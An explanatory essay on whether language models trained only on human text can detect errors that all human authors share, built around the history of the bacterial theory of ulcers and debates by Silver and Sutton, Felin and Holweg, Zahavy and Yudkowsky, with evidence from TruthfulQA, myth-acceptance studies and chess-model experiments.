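# Can AI systems trained only on human text discover errors that all humans share?

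## What is a collective blind spot, and what does a model trained on text learn?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers build it by training it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, so at first it can learn only from what people wrote down. That writing contains many mistakes. Most matter little to a reader who has the whole collection, because other authors got the same point right. But in a few cases, nearly everyone who wrote on the subject made the same mistake, and the collection contains no correction that anybody accepted. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on that collection could find such a mistake. According to one well-known argument, it would inherit the error.

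A collective blind spot is an error or omission that nearly everyone who writes about a subject shares, so the text contains no accepted correction. Someone may well have published a correction, in an obscure journal or without the standing to be heard, but the blind spot remains until other writers accept the correction.

One author's mistake is a much milder problem than an error everyone shares. If a single textbook misprints a dose, fifty others give it correctly. Independent errors differ from author to author and tend to cancel when a reader pools many sources. Shared errors have a common cause, such as the same teacher, instrument or unexamined assumption, so adding more authors does not remove them.

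In an open controversy, by contrast, both sides are in print and any reader can see that there is something to settle. According to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021), most wrongly rejected theories end up in this position, where the field splits and the better theory keeps some defenders. Near-total rejection is rarer, and the paper's most prominent examples of theories that scientists dropped or ignored too early are Mendel's genetics, Wegener's continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. A blind spot also differs from acknowledged ignorance. Astronomers do not know what dark matter consists of, and they say so in textbooks. With a blind spot, people either already have an answer or do not see that there is a question, so all the undisputed examples come from the past.

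Blind spots can be factual, conceptual, methodological or moral, and these kinds overlap. The belief that the human stomach is sterile was a factual one. A conceptual blind spot lies in the concepts people reason with. Almost all nineteenth-century physicists assumed that two distant events are either simultaneous for everyone or for no one, so they did not ask what an observer would have to do to find out. A methodological blind spot is a shared mistake in how people look. If every laboratory uses a stain that leaves a microbe invisible, researchers will all honestly report that there is no microbe. Slavery is an example of a moral blind spot, since most ancient writers treated it as part of the order of things, although Aristotle mentions people who thought it contrary to nature. Moral cases also differ from the others because it is hard to say what observation would show the correction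 to be right.

### The ulcer case

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed acid and, increasingly, stress. They had decent reasons. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced an operation that cut the vagus nerve, which drives acid secretion. Radomski and colleagues describe it as the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Ulcers also became more common among soldiers in the Second World War, which seemed to support the stress explanation, and physicians went looking for an "ulcer personality". Few physicians thought acid was the only cause. By 1950 many were weighing several causes against the body's resistance, but they rarely considered bacteria.

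Yet people had been seeing bacteria in stomachs for decades. *The Presence of Spirochetes in Human Gastric Mucosa* (Freedberg and Barron, 1940) opens with Bizzozero's 1893 report of spiral organisms in dogs and Krienitz's 1906 report of them in cancer patients. *Helicobacter Connections* (Marshall, 2018) recounts that in the 1960s the anatomist Susumu Ito found a spiral organism in a biopsy of his own stomach and published the picture in a well-known textbook. In 1975 Steer and Colin-Jones saw bacteria in 80% of their patients with gastric ulcer and took them for a species that was possibly a contaminant. A trace is evidence like this, which counts against a common belief although no author has drawn the conclusion.

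The best-known evidence on the other side came from Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist. In 1954 he reported on 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no spiral bacteria in the stomach lining. He attributed earlier sightings to microbes from the mouth that multiplied after death or close to ulcers. But Palmer had used the standard tissue stain, which shows these organisms poorly. Freedberg and Barron, whom he cited, had already stressed that a silver stain shows them well. Warren (1983) wrote that without silver Palmer had, "not surprisingly", found no bacteria.

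According to many later accounts, medicine dropped the bacterial theory because of Palmer's study. Radomski and colleagues tested this by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before he published. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, only one of them in any detail, while 145 contained some form of the word "acid". The search covered one database and one language, and software had indexed many of the entries without human review, so it may have missed some papers, but indexing probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Palmer seems to have confirmed what his colleagues already believed. This makes the case a better example of a blind spot than the usual story does, because there was no single bad study for a careful reader to catch.

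There was some dissent. The Greek physician John Lykoudis treated his own ulcer with antibiotics in 1958 and went on to treat thousands of patients. He could not get an article into the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and a disciplinary committee fined him.

The correction that doctors did accept began in Perth, Western Australia, in June 1979. Warren (2005), in *Helicobacter*, his Nobel lecture, describes a routine biopsy of a badly inflamed stomach with a thin blue line along its surface. Under high power he thought the line consisted of bacteria. His colleagues could not see them, so he applied a silver stain, which showed them in large numbers. Over the following years he found the same organism in about a third of the stomach biopsies he examined. The clinicians he told were not persuaded. They believed that the stomach was sterile, and they asked why nobody had described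 the bacteria before if they were real. People had described them many times, but the descriptions were not generally known. Warren had done what can be called noticing, which means suspecting that a shared belief is wrong. Noticing takes more than seeing the evidence, since Ito had seen the organism in his own stomach and the belief had not changed.

Proposing means stating a better belief to replace the old one. Barry Marshall, a trainee in gastroenterology, joined Warren in 1981, and in 1982 they took biopsies from 100 consenting patients. *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984) reports spiral or curved bacteria in 58 of them. The bacteria were present in 38 of the 40 cases with active inflammation, but in only 2 of the 31 with none. All 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer carried them, as did 18 of the 22 with a gastric ulcer.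 The laboratory first grew the organism by accident. It had been throwing out negative culture plates after two days, as it did with routine samples, and the first 34 attempts yielded nothing. Then the staff left one set of plates in the incubator over the Easter holiday, and colonies appeared.

The two men proposed that the bacteria cause chronic gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and probably ulcers too. They added that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect. Warren recalls that the editors of *The Lancet* wanted the paper but could not find reviewers who believed it. The journal published it only after Martin Skirrow, a specialist in related bacteria, had the work repeated in his laboratory.

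The remaining step was to confirm the new belief by showing that it was better than the old one. Counting patients does not show whether the bacteria cause the damage or move into tissue that something else has already damaged. The traditional test for a suspected microbe, known as Koch's postulates, is to grow the organism in pure culture, give it to a healthy host, and see whether the disease follows. After failing to infect pigs, Marshall drank about a billion of the bacteria himself, in late July 1984 according to Gleed's *Acute gastritis and the Nobel prize*. The published account, *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (1985), describes a volunteer with a normal stomach lining who had a mild illness for fourteen days. He had gastritis on the tenth day, and his stomach lining had largely recovered by the fourteenth.

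Marshall's experiment showed, in one person, that the organism can inflame a healthy stomach. He did not get an ulcer, so the step from gastritis to ulcers was still a proposal, although popular retellings tend to end there and treat the theory as proved. Stronger evidence came from a double-blind trial of 100 ulcer patients in the mid-1980s, for which Marshall gives cure rates of 80% on bismuth plus an antibiotic and 10% on an acid-reducing drug. Groups in Amsterdam, Houston and Vienna reported similar trials between 1990 and 1993. In February 1994 a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health concluded, in *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease*, that infected ulcer patients need antimicrobial drugs in addition to drugs against acid. Doctors had been right that acid matters, but they had missed the main underlying cause of ulcers.

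Warren noticed the bacteria because he had a microscope, a silver stain and an unusual interest in both. Confirming the discovery required evidence from other people's stomachs and took most of the fifteen years between the first slide and the panel.

### What next-word prediction rewards

Given the opening of a document, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). Training compares those probabilities with the word the author wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word a little more likely next time. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, and training reduces the average penalty over billions of predictions.

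Suppose that a collection of medical writing from 1975 contains the phrase "the main cause of ulcers is" a hundred times, followed by "acid" 97 times and "bacteria" three times. If a model trained on this collection gives "acid" the probability *q* and "bacteria" the rest, its average penalty is −0.97 log *q* − 0.03 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.97. The penalty depends on how often each word follows the phrase, not on what actually causes ulcers. A model that gave "bacteria" a probability of 0.9 would be right about the main cause but would have a much higher average penalty.

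*Truthful AI* (2021) describes language modelling as training a system to imitate what humans would write in a given context. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) concludes that a model faithful to text full of false statements should give some probability to false statements. *AI Deception* (2023) treats mimicking text and modelling the world accurately as two separate goals.

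Such a model does not necessarily believe what most people believe, though, because what people write differs from what they believe. People write many things they do not believe, including novels, advertisements, lies, and fair summaries of views they reject. To predict all of this text, a model has to imitate a devout acid theorist and a lone dissenter equally well, depending on who seems to be writing, so it can assign a sentence a high probability without endorsing it. People also leave out much of what they do believe. When Warren was a student, the absence of bacteria from the stomach was "so obvious as to barely rate a mention". A belief that nobody bothers to state leaves few sentences for a model to learn from or a later reader to question, but it still shapes which studies people run and what they report.

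The standard measurement in this area is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions designed to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because people often write them. Some other errors, such as a small model's mistakes in multiplication, occur because the model has not learned its text well enough, and larger models should make fewer of them. But a model may repeat a popular myth because it has learned its text well, so *TruthfulQA* predicted that larger models would do worse on such questions. In 2023, *AI Deception* reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, still answered fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

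The benchmark includes only errors whose corrections were already known, because its makers needed the right answers to build it. For example, one of its myths is that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and the refutation is in print and widely accepted. The benchmark therefore shows that models repeat common errors even when the correction is in print, but it cannot measure what happens when the correction is missing.

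### Three ways to train a model

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, one way to do this, the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely.

A text-only model learns from human writing and gets no feedback from experiments, checkers or outcomes. Rewards based on human judges' ratings don't really change this, because the judges can share the errors in the writing. In 1975, a panel of gastroenterologists would have given a low rating to the answer that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, and rewards from that panel would have trained the model away from the truth.

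The second condition is text plus reasoning with a checker, a program that determines whether a formal result is correct. Examples include a proof assistant (which verifies a mathematical proof step by step), a test suite for software, and a program that applies the rules of chess. With a checker, the model can try something that no human has written and learn that it works. A checker is less useful for ulcers because it could verify the statistics in a paper, but no program can calculate whether there are bacteria in a stomach.

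That requires the third condition, text plus contact with the world, where the model receives grounded feedback. This is a signal determined by what happens, not by a person's opinion of the answer. Whether colonies grow on the plate by the fifth day does not depend on what the microbiologist expected.

The frontier models of 2026 belong mostly to the second condition and partly to the third. Developers first train them to predict the next word, then use reinforcement learning, with checkers supplying much of the reward in mathematics and programming. The finished systems also search the web, run code and operate other software. A web search mostly returns more human writing, including its blind spots, whereas running a program returns what the program did. A laboratory result is fully grounded, but reading it during a task doesn't change the model's training unless developers feed the result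 back into it. "Trained only on human text" therefore describes the first stage of these systems. Models that stop at that stage are now mostly built by researchers to find out how much text alone can supply.

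## Why might a model trained on human text be unable to see errors all humans share?

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They mostly argue for AI agents that learn from the results of their own actions, and their argument about inherited errors takes up about a paragraph.

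They start by arguing that a model trained to imitate human reasoning, or to match experts' answers, picks up people's methods of thought as well as their conclusions. If those methods rest on a false assumption, the model may pick that up too. For example, a model trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physics problem in terms of animism, the belief that spirits inhabit objects. A model from 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in terms of God, one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics.

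Silver and Sutton claim that people got past each of these ways of thinking by interacting with the world, when they made hypotheses, ran experiments, observed the results and revised their principles. An artificial agent, they argue, would have to do the same to overturn the false assumptions it has inherited. Without that contact, they write, an agent, "no matter how sophisticated", will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

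The argument starts with what a model *may* inherit and ends with an unqualified prediction. That step depends on the historical claim, which a list of four dates and four worldviews doesn't establish. Experiments accompanied some of these changes, but people might still have found the errors by thinking harder about what was already written. Quantum mechanics is also an odd last entry, since physicists have not overturned it.

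Silver and Sutton give a separate reason for pessimism about models that learn from human ratings. A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater underrates, a limit they call an "impenetrable ceiling". Human feedback can avoid this limit when it reports a result. A person who eats a cake and says how it tasted is reporting a fact about it, whereas an expert who scores the recipe is guessing. Even without seeing results, people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, such as a short proof of a hard theorem. But they fail to recognise the right answer when they share a blind spot, as a panel of gastroenterologists would have in 1975 if asked to rate the claim that bacteria cause ulcers.

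Their main example of a system that has escaped these limits is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans, then generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to find which attempts worked. AlphaProof went beyond its human examples without observing anything outside mathematics. The example therefore supports the claim that human judgement is a poor source of reward, but not the claim that a model needs contact with the world. The "echo chamber" prediction is more plausible for facts about the stomach than for mathematical theorems.

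The argument is older than their paper, and it is hard to say who made it first. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, had described part of it by 2021 with *TruthfulQA*'s idea of imitative falsehoods. By April 2023, the stronger claim that a model trained on human text cannot surpass the people who wrote it was common enough for the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to publish a rebuttal, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. In an undated forum comment about that rebuttal, Connor Blake doubted that text contains enough information for valid predictions about complex subjects, because humans make mistakes and language is imprecise.

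Rogers and Teehankee (2025), in *Misaligned from Within*, apply the idea to management using action science, which studies the gap between the principles people profess and the ones they act on. In a case study of a model working as a human-resources consultant, they found that its advice sounded professional but reinforced the defensive habits behind the client's problems. They conclude that the model "inherits our cognitive blind spots". One case can't show how common this is, but it gives reason to worry that models inherit bad habits of reasoning as well as false facts, and people wouldn't think to check such habits against a reference work.

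### When more text does not help

The core of the argument does not depend on how language models work. Bayes' rule describes how a reader should change their confidence in two rival hypotheses, A and B, after reading a text:

odds of A against B after reading = odds before reading × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

The fraction compares how likely people are to write that text if A is true with how likely they are to write it if B is true. If they are equally likely to write it either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

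Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of the hypothesis that bacteria cause most ulcers. Suppose also that every laboratory uses a stain that hides the bacteria and no doctor tries antibiotics, so doctors write the same papers whether or not the hypothesis is true. The reader's odds then stay at 1 to 4, even after a million papers. This holds for any reader, however intelligent, because the papers contain no information about whether the hypothesis is true.

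The condition is strict, though. If each paper is even slightly more likely under A, say by a factor of 1.1, then fifty independent papers multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and odds of 1 to 4 become roughly 29 to 1. Papers that repeat the same observation count only once. The real ulcer literature did contain papers that favored A, including the reports of silver-stained slides from 1940. The Bayes argument therefore applies in full only where the text contains no such evidence.

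Bayes' rule also assumes a reader who has already worked out everything that follows from what they have read, which no real reader has done. People can hold two conflicting beliefs for years before they notice the conflict, and noticing it should change their odds even if they have read nothing new. So the rule allows a model or a person to learn more from a library by thinking about it.

Counting sources runs into the same difficulty when the sources share an error. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With independent sources that are each right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that all the sources copied one mistaken authority, the majority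 will be wrong at least 20% of the time, no matter how many sources there are.

| Number of sources | Chance that the majority is wrong, if all are independent | The same, with a 20% chance that all copy one mistaken authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 11 | 25% | 40% |
| 101 | 2% | 22% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | 20% |

A careful reader might detect the copying from how closely the sources agree. Independent sources of this quality would split about 61 to 40, so if all 101 agree, they very probably have a common origin, and the reader should treat them as a single source. That is a useful reason for doubt, but it doesn't reveal the right answer. Agreement also isn't always suspicious. Every anatomy book agrees that people normally have two lungs, because this is easy to check. Nearly all the ulcer papers of the 1940s and early 1950s mentioned acid and very few mentioned bacteria, but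 this strongly supports the acid theory only if many of the researchers had looked for bacteria.

### A language model in 1633

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Most of that text, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to Sacrobosco's popular textbook, put the Earth at the centre, so Felin and Holweg argue that the model would call Galileo's view delusional. They accept that the training text might include Copernicus, but they think the volume of older writing would outweigh him. In their account, a language model's only standard of truth is how often people have made a claim, so any correct answer it gives is a by-product of people having written the right thing more often.

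The example doesn't illustrate a collective blind spot well, because by 1633 the correction was in print and people were arguing over it. Copernicus published in 1543. Kepler described the elliptical orbit of Mars in 1609 and issued planetary tables based on a moving Earth in 1627. Galileo reported moons circling Jupiter in 1610 and later the phases of Venus, and he published a long defence of Copernicus in 1632. A model trained on all this would have learned to continue both a page of Kepler and a page of Sacrobosco, so the share of pages supporting each view doesn't determine what it could work out.

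Galileo's reports on Venus were especially hard to reconcile with Ptolemy's system. In that system Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so an observer on Earth should never see it almost fully lit, but Galileo had. A model that connected Ptolemy's geometry with Galileo's report could have rejected the standard view of the previous fourteen centuries from text alone.

The model of 1633 would then have faced a harder choice, between Copernicus's system and that of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Both systems give the same phases of Venus and the same planetary positions, so for these observations the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1, and no number of them would have settled the question. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came later, from tiny shifts in the apparent positions of stars that James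 Bradley reported in 1729 and Friedrich Bessel in 1838. Before that, a reader could prefer Copernicus because Kepler's version was simpler, or because of arguments about motion. The lack of decisive evidence is a better reason to doubt the model than the number of pages that supported Ptolemy.

Felin and Holweg also ask how a model could tell Galileo's unpopular truth from popular nonsense. Brahe also wrote on astrology, which educated people took seriously. In a commentary, the Vatican Observatory accepts this point and notes that many astronomical books of the period had an astrological part. It also compares the imaginary model's answer with the judgement of the Inquisition's own consultants, who called the Sun-centred view "foolish and absurd in philosophy". Those consultants could have looked through a telescope and still made the error, so contact with the world, which a text-only model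 lacks, does not guarantee that such errors will be avoided.

*Theory Is All You Need* uses powered flight as its longest example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about fifty pounds can fly and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin agreed. In 1903, after another inventor's public failure, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about nine weeks after that failure. Felin and Holweg argue that a reader who matched their beliefs to the evidence would have given up, and that the Wrights succeeded because they held a belief that went beyond the evidence and used it to choose their experiments. They call such a mismatch a "data-belief asymmetry" and hold that language models cannot have one.

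They admit they picked this case because it came out well. Plenty of inventors held equally bold beliefs and were wrong, so boldness helps people propose new ideas but does nothing to confirm them. Proposing bold ideas also seems to be easy for a model. In *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need"*, Hunter (2024) asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it answered no. When Hunter first told it to act as a creative scientist who develops theories of unexpected phenomena, it produced a short speculation about rudimentary awareness arising from quantum states in the table. So a model can generate a contrarian claim on request, though this example also shows why that isn't enough. Hunter accepts that a model that cannot act on its environment cannot create new knowledge about it.

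Part of Felin and Holweg's case is out of date. They describe language models as repeating memorised answers, and cite ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to defeat memorisation, as a test of whether a system can do more. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC. But current models have also had a great deal of training in which a checker grades their answers, so we can't tell from the score what training on text alone would have achieved.

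### Einstein without new observations

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a stronger historical test. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses it to argue that language models cannot make this kind of discovery. But his account of how Einstein developed the theory is hard to reconcile with Silver and Sutton's claim that people needed experiments to get beyond Newton.

According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Newton's theory of gravity fit the data with one known exception, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they named Vulcan. Einstein was bothered instead by a conflict between theories. In Newton's physics, gravity acts directly across empty space, whereas in Maxwell's theory, electricity and magnetism act through fields that fill the space between objects. Einstein's own special theory of relativity, from 1905,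 also covered only observers moving at constant speed in a straight line, and he saw no reason to single them out.

Einstein had the decisive idea in 1907. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects "fall" to the floor at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists now call the equivalence principle. Experiments had already shown that all bodies fall alike, to within about one part in a billion, but nobody had drawn this conclusion. Einstein needed another eight years to turn the idea into equations. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered almost the right mathematical object but rejected it because they wrongly believed it could not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. In November 1915 Einstein found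 that his revised equations gave the observed drift of Mercury, and a week later he presented the finished theory.

Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction draws out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction invents an assumption that would explain something puzzling. He thinks language models are good at induction and quickly getting good at deduction. He accepts that a model searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have flagged the conflict between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time. A model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived general relativity, and might even have caught the mistake of 1913. But he argues that it could not have come up with the equivalence principle, because Einstein did so by imagining what falling feels like, and a language model has no physical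 experience of falling. Zahavy proposes connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can act.

So a text-only model might have noticed the problem and worked out the consequences of a solution, but it could not have proposed one. Silver and Sutton instead say the obstacle is a lack of new observations to test inherited beliefs against. The two explanations can't both be right about general relativity. If almost no observation required the theory, a shortage of observations was not what held physicists back.

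The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because Einstein did depend on experiments. Physicists had spent centuries measuring how bodies fall and decades measuring how light and magnets behave. But they had published those results before 1907, and the drift of Mercury's orbit had been in print since the nineteenth century. The main missing observation was the bending of starlight by the Sun, which Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured during an eclipse in 1919. Apart from Mercury's drift, the published observations hardly favoured either theory. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odds moved because Einstein worked out what other well-supported beliefs implied. This is more encouraging for a text-only model than either paper's conclusion. But the case is unusually favourable, because physics before 1915 had theories precise enough to contradict each other on paper, and medicine had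 no comparable theory implying that bacteria live in the stomach.

Zahavy's history is sounder than the claim he bases on it, that models are "structurally incapable" of the missing step. He argues that Newton's theory fitted the data so well that a learning system would have had no error to correct. That would be true of a program trained to predict the positions of planets, but a language model has to predict what physicists write, and physicists were writing about the conflict between Newton's and Maxwell's theories. He also relies on Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but this describes how one person made the discovery, and another route may exist. *LLMs can't jump* reports no experiment. Training a model only on physics from before 1905 would test the claim more directly, and researchers have begun to build such models.

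### Predicting an error without sharing it

Yudkowsky replies that these models are trained to predict what people will write, not to imitate them, and that predicting someone can take more ability than being that person. One of his examples is a list of lines that each give the product of two prime numbers, then the primes. Whoever made the list could easily choose the primes first and multiply them. A model reading from left to right has to factorise the product to predict the primes, which is far harder for large numbers. Another example is the results section of a scientific paper, where the next words depend on what happened in the experiment. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general point that text is the "shadow" of the processes that caused it, and that learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

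Yudkowsky applies this to mistakes by imagining an actress who knows a man so well that she can guess which errors he will make. She plays him on stage, errors included, but she is not as error-prone as he is. In the same way, a model might reproduce human mistakes because it understands the people who make them. Yudkowsky argues that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, though he doesn't claim that the models of 2023 were anywhere near as good as the actress.

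Knowing the truth helps a model predict errors that differ from person to person. When children get 7 × 8 wrong, for example, many of their answers will be nearby entries in the multiplication table, such as 49 or 63, so a model that knows the table can predict the mistakes better than one that doesn't. Knowing the truth gives no such advantage when everyone makes the same error. If every doctor writes that acid causes ulcers, a model can predict the sentence perfectly without knowing that it is wrong. Training rewards knowledge of the truth only where the truth affects what people write. The ulcer literature had a few such places. A model that knew bacteria can cause ulcers would have given a higher probability than other models to the 1975 paper that reported bacteria in most patients with gastric ulcer. But a few such papers among thousands would reward that knowledge only weakly.

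*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) starts from nearly the same premise as Yudkowsky but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper argues that it would be "shocking" if models that match human language so closely had not also captured important parts of the human process behind it, and that process includes harmful biases. Both conclusions could be true of the same model, which could represent a belief as a common mistake and still repeat it when asked a plain question, because that is how the most likely author would answer.

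A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the post establishes only what the training task is, while its title makes a claim about the trained system. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws that distinction in its title. The objection also applies to sceptics such as Felin and Holweg. If the training task doesn't determine how a model works inside, they can't infer from it that a model only tracks how often people make a claim.

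Text also records how people find their mistakes, which Silver and Sutton's sequence of worldviews leaves out. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out that human writing is full of measuring, arguing, citing and correcting, and that a text-only model can pick up some of that structure. For a model trained on the medicine of 1975, the training text would have included Koch's postulates many times. If asked how to find out whether a microbe causes a disease, the model might well have described the experiment that Marshall later did on himself, but it could not have supplied the result. The paper expects text-only models to do well where plentiful, stable text reflects the facts well, and badly on facts that are recent or obscure or that depend on perception and measurement. It adds that the same training can lead a model to write a plausible laboratory result for an experiment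 nobody has run.

### What models do with common errors

Early evidence suggested that models would repeat human errors more as they improved. *TruthfulQA* tested the leading models of 2021 on 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did best, answering 58% of them truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 truthfully. In most model families, the largest model was the least truthful. In one family, it scored 17% lower than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless.

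The researchers had dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, which partly explains its low score. But the same trend appeared in models that had not been used to choose the questions. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those versions. This makes it unlikely that the wording had confused the larger models, and fairly likely that they had learned the myths.

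That trend did not last. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four newer models whether each of fifty popular beliefs about psychology was true. The beliefs, such as that stress is the primary cause of ulcers, all came from a 2009 book that debunks them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Meta's older Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 24%. The human acceptance rates they used for comparison were 51% and 63%.

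The comparison somewhat favours the models, because every statement on the list was false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would have had a perfect score. The answers were also easy to change. Models accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe". In another test, the researchers had each model write a passage defending a myth, then showed it that passage before asking the question. Acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, although Llama 4 stayed at 4%. When the passages attacked the myths instead, three of the four models accepted no myths. Most of these models had evidently learned both the myths and their refutations, and the context determined which they repeated.

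Koopman and Zuccon could not tell why the models did so much better than people. The training text may have contained more refutations of the myths than endorsements, and the developers had also selected that text and trained the models further to give good answers. Either way, the training text included refutations. Koopman and Zuccon suggest training an openly available model on text chosen to support or refute the myths, so that researchers would know what it had been trained on. Leaving out every refutation would come close to reproducing an error that all humans share.

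## Can human text contain evidence against what its authors believe?

Authors usually write down more than their conclusions. In a medical paper, researchers report which patients they examined, which stain they used and what they saw. A reader can accept all of that while rejecting their interpretation. So a literature can contain evidence of an error even after someone has removed every sentence that refutes it.

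A reader can use such material by pooling enough authors that their independent errors cancel. The reader can also combine facts that no single author has read together, which may imply something new, or find published results that contradict each other, which shows that at least one is wrong even if nobody has said so. Researchers have tested language models or simpler programs on each of these methods. Pooling has the cleanest results, but it helps least against an error that everyone shares.

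### Cancelling independent errors

In chess, a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games that people had played on the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500, the rating Lichess gives newcomers. The models were given no board or rules. They learned to predict the next move from the text of the previous ones, just as other language models predict the next word. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels.

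The models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers changed how the models chose moves. A trained model gives each possible move a probability, and by default it picks at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes the probabilities, usually by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. A low temperature therefore makes the model's most probable move even more probable.

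Suppose that in some position 40 of 100 players find the best move, while the other 60 split evenly among six bad moves. A model that has learned this perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each bad move 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players did. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and close to zero it almost always does. Low temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the most popular move wins. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model needs a low temperature to outperform its best teacher. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score is the average of its teachers' scores, which can't be higher than the best teacher's.

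Now suppose the 60 players who go wrong all make the same tempting capture. The model gives that capture a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, it would still find the best move in 40% of its games, but lowering the temperature makes it blunder every time. So the procedure that removes scattered mistakes makes a shared one more frequent.

The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform the best of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not diverse enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In positions that came up often, they found less variety of moves in the data that included stronger players. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the measure leaves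 out most middle-game positions, which occur only once, and because stronger players may also vary less when they agree on good moves. If the explanation is right, the model failed because of a gap that its players shared. Nearly all the games lack whatever players at 2000 know and players below 1500 don't, so a vote among the weaker players can't supply it.

The successful models also seem to have improved by making fewer blunders rather than by finding new ideas. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, with gains of more than five points in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not, "but just denoising of errors".

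Several of the same researchers then asked what happens when mistakes are not independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented fictional people and places and had simulated authors write about them. In one experiment, each author got only 20% of the facts right and the rest wrong at random. A small model trained on 100 such authors still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives and the right one only had to be the most common.

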